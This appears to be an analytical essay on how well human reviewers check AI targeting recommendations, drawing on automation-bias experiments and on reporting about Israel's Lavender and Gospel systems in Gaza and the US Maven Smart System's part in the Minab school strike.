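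Part of the gap between these results and West Point's comes from how the rates were calculated. Holbrook and colleagues counted only disagreements, and their reversals include changes from a wrong answer to a right one. The closest West Point figures are the rough estimates of 11 and 35 percent, which are still much lower.

Differences between the tasks probably explain most of the rest. In the easier aircraft rounds, participants had a picture and a guide to match it against. In the drone task, they had to remember something they had seen for less than a second, and their confidence in their first answers averaged about 55 percent. Those who deferred to the robot had been less sure than those who kept their answers. Online participants also rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, and because nobody told them whether they had been right, they couldn't discover that its advice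 was random. The robot's humanlike manner made little difference, since people reversed their answers 65 percent of the time when a machine displayed its advice in a text box and 68 percent of the time when an animated humanoid gave it.

### Experiments with soldiers and under time pressure

In newer studies, military participants have often given AI advice less weight. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, describes two experiments with a replica of an AI system for military targeting. The participants were 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract that the security writer Schneier (2026) reprinted in *AI for Military Support*. Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers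 than from the software. The difference was largest when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants got more detailed information. The team found no automation bias, though Shereshevsky warns against relying too heavily on a single study.

This is good evidence that soldiers do not automatically defer to a targeting program, but weaker evidence that they would catch its mistakes, because they could approve fewer strikes without identifying the mistaken ones. If the software was less reliable than the officers, the reluctance was sensible, and "aversion" is the wrong word for it. Likewise, the added detail made people as willing to accept the software's advice as an officer's, but this is an improvement only if the software's advice is as good.

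Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, came closer to measuring whether people catch errors. In 2024 they put 81 Australian trainee officers in charge of a simulated remote gun. Each trainee watched twelve clips, about 20 seconds long, of a stranger approaching friendly troops, and could shoot him by clicking on him. Some clips carried labels like those of image-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither right nor wrong labels made a statistically significant difference to whether the trainees chose correctly. The object the stranger carried mattered far more. In one set of clips, the trainees did much worse when he carried a camera than when he carried a rifle.

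The trainees may have ignored the labels because the researchers had warned them that some would be inaccurate, or because they trusted their own eyes. The experiment, with 81 people, may also have been too small to detect a moderate effect. If the trainees did ignore the labels, they avoided being misled by the wrong ones but missed the help of the correct ones, even in the camera clips where help would have been useful.

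In Parakh and Feigh's *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026), 26 video-game players commanded a naval force with two AI advisers. One recommended how many aircraft to keep for defence, and the other how many to send on the attack. Players had 30 seconds to make each decision while the battle went on, and they saw their score only after a series of decisions. After a bad result, they often failed to identify which decision had caused it and blamed the wrong adviser. The players were civilians in a game, but commanders also learn results late and have several sources of advice, so experience may not teach them which source to distrust.

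None of these studies tested senior officers. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges and found that they trusted AI more when its purpose was non-lethal, when humans kept some control and when there was international oversight. But he asked about attitudes, and officers who say they want human control may still miss a bad recommendation when they are tired.

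### A thousand recommendations

Suppose a program recommends 1,000 targets and 100 of them are wrong. If wrong advice sways reviewers at the cadets' rate of 8.3 percent, they approve about 8 of the 100 because of it. At the public's rate of 18.2 percent, they approve about 18. If reviewers approve everything without looking, they approve all 100.

These numbers are too optimistic because they leave out cases where the reviewer would have made the same mistake unaided. The practice scores allow a rough correction. Reviewers as accurate as the cadets would get 23 of the 100 wrong by themselves, and reviewers as accurate as the public would get 48 wrong.

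| Who reviews the 100 wrong recommendations | Pass because the advice changed a right answer | Pass in total, counting reviewers who were already wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People like the cadets | 8 | about 31 |
| People like the public sample | 18 | about 66 |
| Nobody, in effect | – | 100 |

The corrected totals are probably still too low, because they assume that people do as well under time pressure as they did in untimed practice. They also leave out how many of the 900 sound recommendations these reviewers would refuse, which nobody can estimate without a usable figure for algorithm aversion.

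The number of recommendations that get a real review can matter more than who reviews them. Based on the middle column, replacing the public with cadets keeps out about ten more errors. But if the cadets examine only half of the list and approve the rest without review, 50 errors get through in the unexamined half and the cadets miss about 4 more, for a total of about 54. Giving well-trained reviewers twice as many targets as they can read would therefore let through far more errors than their training had kept out.

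### Why the rates may not carry over to war

The West Point survey took a median of twelve minutes. Its participants weren't exhausted, and they saw too few recommendations to grow complacent, as people tend to when a system has been right for weeks. In the pathology experiment described earlier, time pressure increased reliance on AI advice and made wrong advice more damaging. The aircraft task also had short time limits, but no participant had to do it for a whole night shift.

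Participants in the aircraft task could also check the advice against a picture. A targeting officer may have only the material that the software selected, as the Patriot crew in 2003 had little beyond the radar data that had caused the computer's error. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a study by the policy institute IAPS, argues that recommendations from such systems are hard to verify independently in a short time. In that respect, a targeting cell's situation may be closer to the drone experiment than to the aircraft one.

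The West Point figures do not include errors of omission. Participants could not revise their answers when they received no advice, so the experiment could not show whether people relax when a machine raises no alarm.

Real stakes could raise or lower the error rate. Soldiers who know a family may die might check more carefully, and the Israeli results on collateral damage give this some support. But soldiers might fire sooner if they think they are about to die themselves. An organisation can also cause errors even when the individual is not biased. Kahn and colleagues point out that senior people are at fault if they tell staff in standing procedures to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. A survey taken alone at a computer does not reproduce the pressure from a commander when a target list is late.

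Cadets may not be typical of the people who would do this work either. Kahn and colleagues want the experiment repeated with sergeants, mid-career officers and other services. More experience could make people better at spotting errors, or it could accustom them to accepting what the system displays.

### Remedies

A popular proposal is to have reviewers commit to an answer before they see the machine's. This gives them a view of their own to defend, and it leaves a record of how often they changed their minds after seeing the machine's answer. In both the aircraft and the drone experiments, every participant answered first, so neither can show how much it helps. The drone results do show that it isn't enough, since participants still abandoned their answer in more than half of the rounds where the robot disagreed. Answering first also takes longer, so a busy unit would be tempted to drop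 it.

The West Point comparison is encouraging for training, but people were not randomly assigned to four years of military education, so the education may not explain the difference. The curve Horowitz and Kahn found suggests that a short introduction to AI could even backfire by taking people from ignorance to the level of knowledge at which they rely on AI most. This is speculative, because the study compared different people and did not follow anyone through a course. Practice at the underlying task seems safer, because people who could identify aircraft themselves relied less on advice.

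Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when the adviser was described as "extensively tested" and in 4.6 percent when it was described as still in testing. (The paper's summary tables give overall switching rates about twice as high as its text does, so the ratio is more reliable than the levels.) The matched public sample hardly reacted to the description. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. The response was reasonable given what the cadets were told, but the "extensively tested" adviser was wrong just as often as the other one, because the researchers had randomised accuracy separately from the description. An armed force that certifies its systems carelessly would mislead its most attentive officers in the same way.

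Simple warnings have had mixed results. The Australian trainees were warned and seem to have disregarded the labels, both correct and incorrect. The drone participants heard from the robot that it could be wrong, but still deferred to it in most disagreements. The Australians could see the stranger on the screen, and a warning is much easier to act on when there is other evidence to consider.

A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that the most effective designs get users to engage critically with an output and verify it independently. Explanations are less dependable, since those that were too simple or too demanding could increase misplaced trust, especially among people who knew little about AI. Reading a program's reasons for choosing a building can help a reviewer understand the program, but the reviewer still needs a recent photograph or a second source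 to check the building itself.

Such checks take time that reviewers may not have. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked specialists in psychology and computer science to check an AI's marking of 82 student answers in 20 minutes, less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the kinds of mistake the AI was prone to, or to concentrate on borderline cases. The researchers recorded how these approaches felt but did not test which caught the most errors. A targeting cell could divide its time similarly if someone had tested the software thoroughly enough to know where it tends to fail.

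## Lavender and the Gospel: approving machine-chosen targets in Gaza

Israeli intelligence officers say they tested Lavender, a program that picks out people to attack, about two weeks into the Gaza war that followed the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. They checked several hundred of its selections by hand and judged about 90 percent correct. The army then let officers act on Lavender's selections without examining the reasons for them. The Israeli military disputes this account.

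Lavender scores people by how likely they are to belong to an armed group. Another program, "the Gospel" (Habsora in Hebrew), recommends buildings and other structures to bomb. Both are decision-support systems because neither can launch a weapon. The military says an officer must approve every recommendation.

Two investigations supply most of the public evidence. Abraham (2024) interviewed six intelligence officers for *‘Lavender’*, published by +972 Magazine, an outlet run by Palestinian and Israeli journalists, and its Hebrew sister site Local Call. Dwoskin (2024) drew on documents and more than a dozen people familiar with the systems for *Israel Built An ‘AI Factory’ For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza*, a Washington Post article republished by the NZ Herald.

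### From data to strike

The Gospel eased a shortage of targets. According to Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, analysts used to produce 50 new targets a year in Gaza, and the machine produced 100 a day. Dwoskin describes the Gospel as an umbrella system that draws on many smaller algorithms. One searches satellite photographs for a fabric that Hamas used to hide digging for buried rockets. An analyst vets each proposal, and a senior officer then enters it in the "target bank", the military's store of targets. On 2 November 2023 the military announced that the Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets.

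Lavender starts with surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, such as phone records, movements, photographs and social contacts. In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), the computer scientist Rainer Rehak explains that the program has a small set of confirmed militants but no matching set of confirmed civilians, so it scores everyone else from 1 to 100 by how closely they resemble the known militants. A score of 80 therefore need not mean an 80 percent chance that someone is a militant.

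Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant can raise a person's score, and so can changing phones or addresses often, but people fleeing bombardment also move house and lose or lend their phones. One of Abraham's sources, who worked with the team that trained Lavender, said the training examples of "Hamas operatives" included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. Including these employees makes the program flag more people who behave like civil servants.

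Someone then has to set a threshold, the score above which a person becomes a potential target. The software cannot determine the right threshold because it depends on how many mistakes a commander will accept. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said his superiors kept demanding more targets and that on days when the list ran out, "we attacked at a lower threshold". Four of the six officers gave the figure of 37,000 people, which refers to the list at its longest. B. said the total changed constantly and that looser settings brought in police and civil defence workers.

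After a human check, another program, "Where's Daddy?", alerted the army when the marked person entered the family home. Abraham's sources said the army preferred unguided bombs for junior militants to save expensive ones, although unguided bombs could destroy a whole building with everyone in it. The military replies that most of its munitions are precision-guided and that its aircraft calculate release points to make unguided bombs accurate.

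Software also helped to estimate how many civilians a bomb would kill. A soldier told Dwoskin about a campaign against some fifty buildings in northern Gaza. His unit counted the mobile phones connecting to a nearby tower and divided that number by the number of people thought to live in the district. If the result was 25 percent or less, the display turned green and the unit could send the building to a commander. If 480 of a district's 1,000 residents remain and half of those are children without phones, the program counts 240 people, reports 24 percent and shows green, even though 48 percent of the residents are still there.

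Dwoskin adds that senior commanders were not told whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or from human sources. An analyst could open the underlying information, but the commanders could not adjust their trust according to the source.

### What officers checked

| Point in dispute | Abraham's sources | Dwoskin's sources | Israeli military |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Lavender does | Scores nearly everyone in Gaza | Scores people for likely membership | Cross-references intelligence in "simply a database" |
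| Time for each review | About 20 seconds, according to one officer | From three minutes to five hours | No figure, but analysts must examine each target independently |
| Content of the check | For junior militants, only that the target was male | One human source instead of two; at times only that the target was male, or nothing | Analysts verify that the target meets legal definitions |
| Civilian deaths allowed for one junior militant | 15 or 20, according to two officers | About 15, from soldiers' testimony to an Israeli rights group | No fixed number; commanders assess each strike |

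The IDF (Israel Defense Forces) states in an undated reply to the Guardian that it uses no AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". This is hard to believe, because three people described Lavender's scoring to Dwoskin, and Abraham obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of an Israeli military AI centre explained a system that ranks people by their similarity to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," the officer said, though he also stressed that people make the final decisions.

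The rest of the denial is compatible with much of the testimony. The IDF cites its directives, which require an independent examination, while the officers describe what they did in the first weeks of the war. Both accounts could be accurate if units ignored the directives or if commanders relaxed them for junior militants.

The two estimates of review time could also both be right. B.'s estimate of 20 seconds is for junior men whom Lavender had marked, after the army approved its wider use. Dwoskin's range covers recommendations from both systems, and a five-hour review may have been for a senior commander or a complicated building. Still, B. is one officer, and nobody has published enough records to show whether his routine was typical.

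Kahn and colleagues, whose West Point experiment found fairly low rates of automation bias among cadets, consider the early reports of reviews lasting seconds "likely incorrect". They think the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders accepted under Israel's rules of engagement. Dwoskin's article, which they cite, supports their emphasis on rules but not their dismissal of the reports of cursory reviews. One of her sources said that analysts at first halved their checking, which he thought acceptable in a war, and then "sometimes cut all the work".

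All these witnesses are anonymous, and some may have wanted to discredit the war. But *+972 and Local Call*, a profile by the Global Investigative Journalism Network, reports that Abraham speaks both to whistleblowers and to people who see nothing wrong in what they did. B. seems closer to the second group, since he said the system had "proven itself". If so, he had less reason to exaggerate the shortcut he was defending. Abraham also works under military censorship, which can remove details that would help others check a story.

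### What investigators learned in 2025 and 2026

Later reporting has covered the technology more than the reviews. In an investigation carried by Fortune (2025), the Associated Press drew on internal documents, data and interviews. It found that the military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI technology rose steeply after the Hamas attack, and it identified faulty data and flawed algorithms as possible causes of errors in target selection.

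The main new testimony comes from the documentary *NAZA*, whose title is the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. Its directors, Abraham and Szor (2026), say they interviewed 24 soldiers, most of them intelligence officers. Abraham had already published some of the same testimony, so the film does not independently confirm the 2024 reports.

The IDF responded on 11 September 2026 that nobody could verify who the witnesses were or whether they had served. Later that month, a military official said that targeting has seven stages and that the people in the film worked only in the first, with no access to the others, according to i24NEWS's *IDF: ‘NAZA’ documentary misrepresents Gaza targeting process* (2026). If so, other checks might have followed a careless one at the first stage. But Abraham and Szor describe one of their witnesses as an officer who gave the clearance to bomb. The military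 also denied letting AI select targets, according to Ben Kimon's *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film* (2026).

None of this has produced a better estimate of the error rate or a figure for the typical review time. In October 2026, Keating's *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* still relied on +972's figure of 10 percent. The British defence institute RUSI argued in *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims unless the military opens its systems to them.

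### Ten percent of 37,000

A 10 percent error rate on a list of 37,000 people would mean that 3,700 were listed by mistake. This isn't an estimate of wrongful deaths, because the army did not strike everyone on the list, some strikes missed their target, and many of the dead were relatives and neighbours whom Lavender had never marked.

If the officers checked a random sample of 300 names, the true rate could plausibly be between about 7 and 13 percent, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people on the full list. A larger sample would narrow this range but would not solve two other problems.

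Lowering the threshold for marking someone as a militant changes the error rate. Suppose 20,000 people score 80 or more and 10 percent of them are misidentified, so the list has 2,000 mistakes. An officer then lowers the threshold to 70, which adds 17,000 people who resemble known militants less closely. If 30 percent of them are misidentified, the list grows to 37,000 people with 7,100 mistakes, an error rate of 19 percent. A test run at the old threshold would still be accurate for people who score 80 or more. Only the total of 37,000 comes from the reporting, but any useful score should produce the same pattern, because people with lower scores are less likely to be militants. If the army tested Lavender at a strict setting and then loosened it, the estimate of 3,700 mistakes, or 10 percent of the list, is too low.

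It is also unclear what counted as correct. Abraham reports that the check measured whether people in the sample were affiliated with Hamas, but elsewhere he describes the remaining 10 percent as people outside its military wing. A Hamas police officer could count as correct under the first definition but not the second. If the checkers used the first, the share of people outside the military wing could be well above 10 percent.

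B. defended the statistical approach by saying he trusted it more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He may be right about the accuracy of each judgement, since nobody has published an error rate for analysts working by hand. But earlier lists held only a few dozen senior operatives. If analysts had been wrong about one in five people on a list of fifty, they would have made ten mistakes. A program with half that error rate would make 3,700 mistakes on a list of 37,000.

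### What a check for men can catch

According to Abraham's sources, reviewers listened for a male voice because the armed groups have no women in their ranks, so a woman on the list was probably a mistake. This check would catch a militant's phone that had passed to his wife, but not one that had passed to his son or brother, which B. called a common error.

If women made up a quarter of the 3,700 mistakes, a perfect check would remove 925 of them and leave 2,775 men. The real share of women may well be lower, because several of the errors the officers described, such as flagging police officers or men with the same name as a militant, mostly affect men. The check would never catch a man whom Lavender had wrongly marked, however alert the reviewer was.

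The check also did not show whether the man was still at home when the bomb fell. Abraham's sources said the army sometimes destroyed a house after the target had left, because officers had not verified his location in real time.

### Trust, rules or time

Automation bias describes these reviewers poorly, because they had no duty to look at evidence that might have contradicted Lavender. They also knew about its 10 percent error rate, and B. did not think he was exercising judgement: "I had zero added value as a human." Reviewers may still have trusted the machine too much. Officers said they came to treat its output "as if it were a human decision", and they dropped checks after seeing it succeed, which is how automation bias usually develops.

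Commanders may instead have chosen permissive rules. The army had previously reserved home bombings for senior commanders. Abraham's sources said that after 7 October it made every member of Hamas's armed wing a target, regardless of rank. Dwoskin's sources said the military cut the number of human sources needed to confirm a Lavender prediction from two to one. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the military, told her that in 2014 the accepted ratio was one civilian for a high-level militant, far below the figures soldiers gave for this war. These are decisions about acceptable risk, and a reviewer who followed these rules perfectly would still have approved many wrong targets. The IDF says its legal policy did not change during the war.

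Political leaders also pressed the army for more strikes. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, a strongly critical opinion essay, cites an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. In that account, the chief of staff reported 1,500 strikes, and Prime Minister Netanyahu asked why there had not been 5,000. Told that the army lacked that many approved targets, Netanyahu said he didn't care about targets. By 10 November the army had announced 15,000 strikes. Ben Daniel argues that politicians intended the destruction and that AI supplied the means. This seems right at least for the list of junior militants, because analysts investigating each person by hand could not have produced tens of thousands of names in weeks.

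The remaining explanation is a shortage of time, but the staffing figures weaken it. Dwoskin reports that about 300 soldiers staffed the target centre around the clock. If each worked eight hours a day, they had 2,400 working hours a day. Reviewing 37,000 names for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours, less than a tenth of one day's capacity. Spending an hour on each name would have taken about fifteen days. The reviews would have taken longer than these estimates because not all of the soldiers were reviewers, and they also had to vet the Gospel's proposals. Even so, this workforce could have spent far more than 20 seconds on each name. B. said he handled dozens of targets a day in this way, and sixty of them would have taken him twenty minutes.

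The work was also less urgent than air defence. The Patriot crew in 2003 had one minute because a missile seemed to be heading for them. Days before a strike, an analyst can investigate whether a man belongs to Hamas's armed wing, and only his presence in the house needs a last-minute check. Reviews were short mainly because commanders wanted more strikes sooner and, as one officer told Abraham, did not consider junior militants worth the manpower.

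The public evidence therefore suggests that permissive rules were the main reason for the strikes on junior militants. Overtrust may have played a larger part among commanders, if they took one successful sample as proof that the program would stay accurate at every threshold. Military records could show whether they did.

| Record | If reviewers trusted the machine too much | If commanders set permissive rules | If time was too short |
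|---|---|---|---|
| Orders on the minimum check | They required a full review, which officers skipped | They required little more than confirming that the target was male | They required a full review, but the workload made it impossible |
| Time spent on each review | Short even on quiet days | Short on all days, as the orders allowed | Long on quiet days and short on busy ones |
| Refusals of wrong targets | Rare, even with contrary evidence in the file | Limited to the grounds that the orders recognised | Common on quiet days and rare on busy ones |
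| Response to officers' objections | Few officers objected | Superiors overruled them | Superiors agreed but could not spare the staff |

A dated log of every change to the threshold, naming whoever ordered it, would show how much of the list came from commanders' choices. The overall refusal rate would show much less, because if the only reason officers could refuse a target was that she was a woman, the rate would mostly measure how many women Lavender had marked.

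## Maven and the strike on the Minab school

Israeli officers approved many of Lavender's selections after checking very little. But when a missile hit a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, the cause was outdated US military records. They still described the building as part of a naval base, so even an officer who read the file carefully would probably have seen a lawful target.

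American staff planned that day's strikes with the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system that helped them hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Early commentators blamed AI for the deaths at the school, but officials soon blamed people instead. Later reports say Maven played a part in the sequence of errors, but the Pentagon has not published its inquiry, and most of the details come from anonymous officials.

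### From a drone camera to a strike order

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to sort through drone video with software. Google supplied early technology but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, distinguishes the wider project, which includes programs that recognise objects in images, from the Maven Smart System, the platform where staff see and use the results. In 2024 the platform drew on 179 data sources at US Central Command, the headquarters that later ran the war in Iran. The data include satellite pictures, drone video, radar and intercepted communications.

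A user sees all this on one map. Image-recognition software draws a yellow box around a possible target, and an analyst can confirm or correct its label. Once the user selects a target, the software ranks the forces that could hit it by distance, fuel and time to strike. The user picks a force, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that this process used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand.

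In late 2024, Palantir added Anthropic's Claude to Maven. Claude is a large language model, an AI system that is trained on very large amounts of text and can answer questions and write documents. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that commanders can use the combined system to list targets by type and rank them by importance. After an attack, the system can process the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

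Software therefore contributes to nearly every phase of the targeting cycle. A human in the loop still has to approve each strike, but can do so on the same screen that presented the target, the picture and the weapon.

The claim that twenty people using Maven can match the Iraq war's targeting cell of more than two thousand comes from exercises that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024. The older cell handled time-critical targets, such as a missile launcher that may drive away, so the comparison is weak evidence of how many people it takes to verify a long list of fixed buildings. An exercise also doesn't test whether people notice that a barracks has become a school unless the planners include such a case.

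Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. Taken literally, that is three minutes of analysis in every hundred. If software did all the gathering, an analyst could spend the full hundred minutes on one target, or three minutes on each of 33 targets. CSIS says Maven speeds up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor" but cites no test of this. It also says the first day's 1,000 targets were ten times what was possible before Maven, which suggests that the military used much of the saved time to process more targets.

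Public figures for Maven's accuracy are old. Air Force Times repeats a 2024 Bloomberg report that Maven was right about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and that its accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad conditions. CSIS describes dramatic improvement since 2024 but gives no newer error rate. These figures measure how well Maven recognizes objects in images. At Minab there was a building where the records placed one, so perfect object recognition would not have prevented the strike on the school.

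### The school beside the base

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood less than 100 yards from a naval installation of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites an Amnesty International analysis, which found that the school had been inside the installation's perimeter until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016. Some pupils were the children of Guard officers, and others came from local families. The school had its own website.

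Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* pieces together the morning from interviews, video and satellite images. Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40, and the school's staff called parents to pick up their children. At 10:15 state media announced that schools across the country would close. The strike came at around 10:45, according to the provincial governor (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). One father had picked up his ten-year-old son and driven to a supermarket when he heard the explosions.

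The attack hit at least five buildings in the compound. The Associated Press could not establish how many munitions struck the school itself, but a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that two cruise missiles hit it. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that the mission also found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

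Counts of the dead range from 156 to 182. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives the lowest, 156, including 120 children. The London research group Airwars identified 157 victims by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger, and puts the total between 157 and 168. The UN mission also counted 157. Iranian officials have reported more than 175 dead, and The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites Iranian state media for a count of 168 children and 14 teachers, 182 in total. Airwars' count is the best supported because it is based on victims identified by name.

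The United States has not formally accepted responsibility. On 11 March, Turse (2026) reported in *Pentagon Report* that a military inquiry had provisionally attributed the attack to a "targeting error". President Trump said in June that he didn't think the missile was American.

### How the old label survived

The mistaken record came from the Defense Intelligence Agency, which labelled the school as a target and passed the label to Central Command, according to a New York Times report that Gizmodo summarises. One of Turse's sources likewise said that Central Command had used long-outdated coordinates from another defence agency.

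An American analyst had noticed the change of use in 2019 and recorded it in a digital tool that was not linked to the official target database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on a Los Angeles Times investigation, explains why such a note could fail to reach the official database. That database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual data entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. Staff reviewed the Minab building several times over the years, but nobody corrected the entry.

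Central Command's workload then grew. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that officials added hundreds of sites to possible target lists in the weeks before the war, though it is unclear whether the school was among them or had been on an older list. According to The New Arab, three sources told CNN that the platform for developing targets carried alerts about out-of-date intelligence, and that senior officers, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to verify it again. Analysts could not update everything before the first strikes. The United States and Israel had chosen when to start the war, so they had at least partly set that deadline themselves.

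In September, Bloomberg reported the findings of Pentagon investigators. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) lists the stale label, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI among the failures in that report. A Chinese summary of the American coverage, 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), adds that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information in the basic intelligence on potential targets. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in the intelligence.

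The CNN and Bloomberg accounts are hard to reconcile. If a warning appeared and commanders ignored it, they knowingly took a risk. If staff took the absence of a warning as a sign that the record was current, they made an error of omission, which the West Point experiment could not test for. Both accounts could be true if Maven displayed the Minab entry without a warning, and the alerts either appeared on a different platform or were general notices that many records were old. Commanders who override warnings need orders that forbid it, while staff who wait for warnings need to know what the software doesn't check.

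At least two further checks might have exposed the mistake. American doctrine includes an optional procedure called target vetting, which tests whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. Nobody has established whether Central Command requested it. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites military sources who say that reviewers normally look over planned targets 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seems odd, they can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images pixel by pixel. It is unclear whether anyone asked for this comparison before the Minab strike.

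The Pentagon had meanwhile cut the staff whose job was to prevent civilian deaths. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth shrank the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which the Pentagon had created at Congress's direction in late 2022. Wes Bryant, who led the center's assessments of civilian harm, told the Associated Press that the cuts stopped its work updating the "no-strike lists" of schools, hospitals and other protected sites. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg found that no civilian-harm specialist assessed the Minab site before the attack, and linked this partly to the cuts.

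The cuts removed a chance to find the error but did not cause it. Bryant said people in the Pentagon already knew the list was out of date when he worked there. The school had been outside the base's wall for years before Hegseth took office. A fully staffed office might still have missed the error because it had so many sites to cover.

Nearly all of this comes from unnamed officials through news outlets that repeat one another. People at Central Command have reason to blame another agency's database, and former members of the civilian-harm office have reason to blame the cuts. The claim that the label was out of date is still well supported, because several groups of reporters heard it from their own sources and commercial satellite images show how the site changed. The evidence about who ignored which warning is much weaker.

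### What a last look can catch

A final reviewer can catch an error only if it conflicts with something in the file or something the reviewer already knows. The Minab file apparently listed a Revolutionary Guard facility where there had been one, next to a base that was still active. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, testified in May that the school stood on an active cruise-missile base, so the building's surroundings supported the listing. An official told the Associated Press that the people who developed the target did not know it was a school, so they had no doubts to pass on to the commander.

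Adding reviewers does little to catch this kind of error. If four reviewers each had an even and independent chance of noticing a mistake, all four would miss it only one time in sixteen. But if they all rely on the same database entry, the last is likely to miss whatever the first missed. This may have happened when the two Patriot batteries reported the same non-existent missile in 2003, and it seems to have happened in the repeated reviews of the Minab building.

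The New York Times, as relayed by The Decoder, reported that the imagery behind the strike was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. Commercial satellite pictures from 2018 already showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch at the site. If the military's images were as clear, they may have shown evidence of the school, and an analyst who looked closely might have questioned the label. A commander approving a long list of targets was much less likely to do so. Albergotti's sources, however, thought that reviewers with outdated information had little reason for doubt unless they compared old images with new ones.

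Reviewers could also have looked outside the file. The school's website was public, and Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. Bryant told Turse that working from outdated imagery was common, but that the first picture and intelligence report are only the start of a targeter's work. Software could show a commander the date of the newest evidence for a building's current use, and a rule could forbid approval when that date is too old. Nobody reviewing the target knew that the building had become a school, but the date would have shown them that no one had checked it since 2019.

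### Eighty-six seconds or twenty-nine minutes

A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. This is the interval between strikes, though critics of fast targeting can cite it as the time available to consider each target. Twenty reviewers, a number taken from the Army's exercises, would have about 29 minutes per target if they worked in parallel around the clock. Small changes in these assumptions change the result a great deal. Neither figure can be taken as the review time in Iran, because nobody has published how many people reviewed targets there or when they did it.

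| Assumption for 1,000 targets | Time for each review |
|---|---|
| One reviewer at a time, for 24 hours | 86 seconds |
| Twenty reviewers at once, for 24 hours without rest | 29 minutes |
| Twenty reviewers in two 12-hour shifts, so ten at once | 14 minutes |
| The same shifts, with two people checking each target | 7 minutes |
| The same shifts, one person per target, over the 48 hours before the war | 29 minutes |
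| The same shifts, one person per target, over the 30 days before the war | About 7 hours |

The last row comes closest to how planners treat a fixed military compound. Albergotti's sources said the Minab base would have been a deliberate target, on a list that the United States had built over decades and that military lawyers examined. Staff could have vetted the target months before the war, so the pace on 28 February does not show how long anyone spent on it.

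A long review would not have been enough by itself either. An analyst with no evidence newer than the old label would still conclude after seven hours that the site was a naval facility, though a recent photograph might show the football pitch within a minute. The relevant measure is how much time analysts had before the war to collect new evidence about each site. If a fresh check takes an hour, twenty analysts working twelve hours a day can recheck 1,000 sites in a little over four days, but they would need about 54 days to recheck 13,000.

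The first-day pace also overstates the later workload. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 342 a day. At that rate, ten reviewers on duty at once would have had 42 minutes per target. But many of the later targets were probably new or mobile, so staff could not have vetted them months earlier, and the time available on the day matters more for them than it did for the school.

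### Software, people and pace

In March, Albergotti argued against blaming AI for the strike. His sources attributed it to the people who compile target lists, and he said AI would have been unlikely to make the mistake, because software can compare satellite images and search the internet faster than analysts can. Officials told the New York Times at about the same time that new technology was an unlikely cause. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, cites earlier American strikes in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015 and ten civilians in 2021. The 2015 strike came two years before Project Maven began, which shows that the military could attack the wrong building without Maven.

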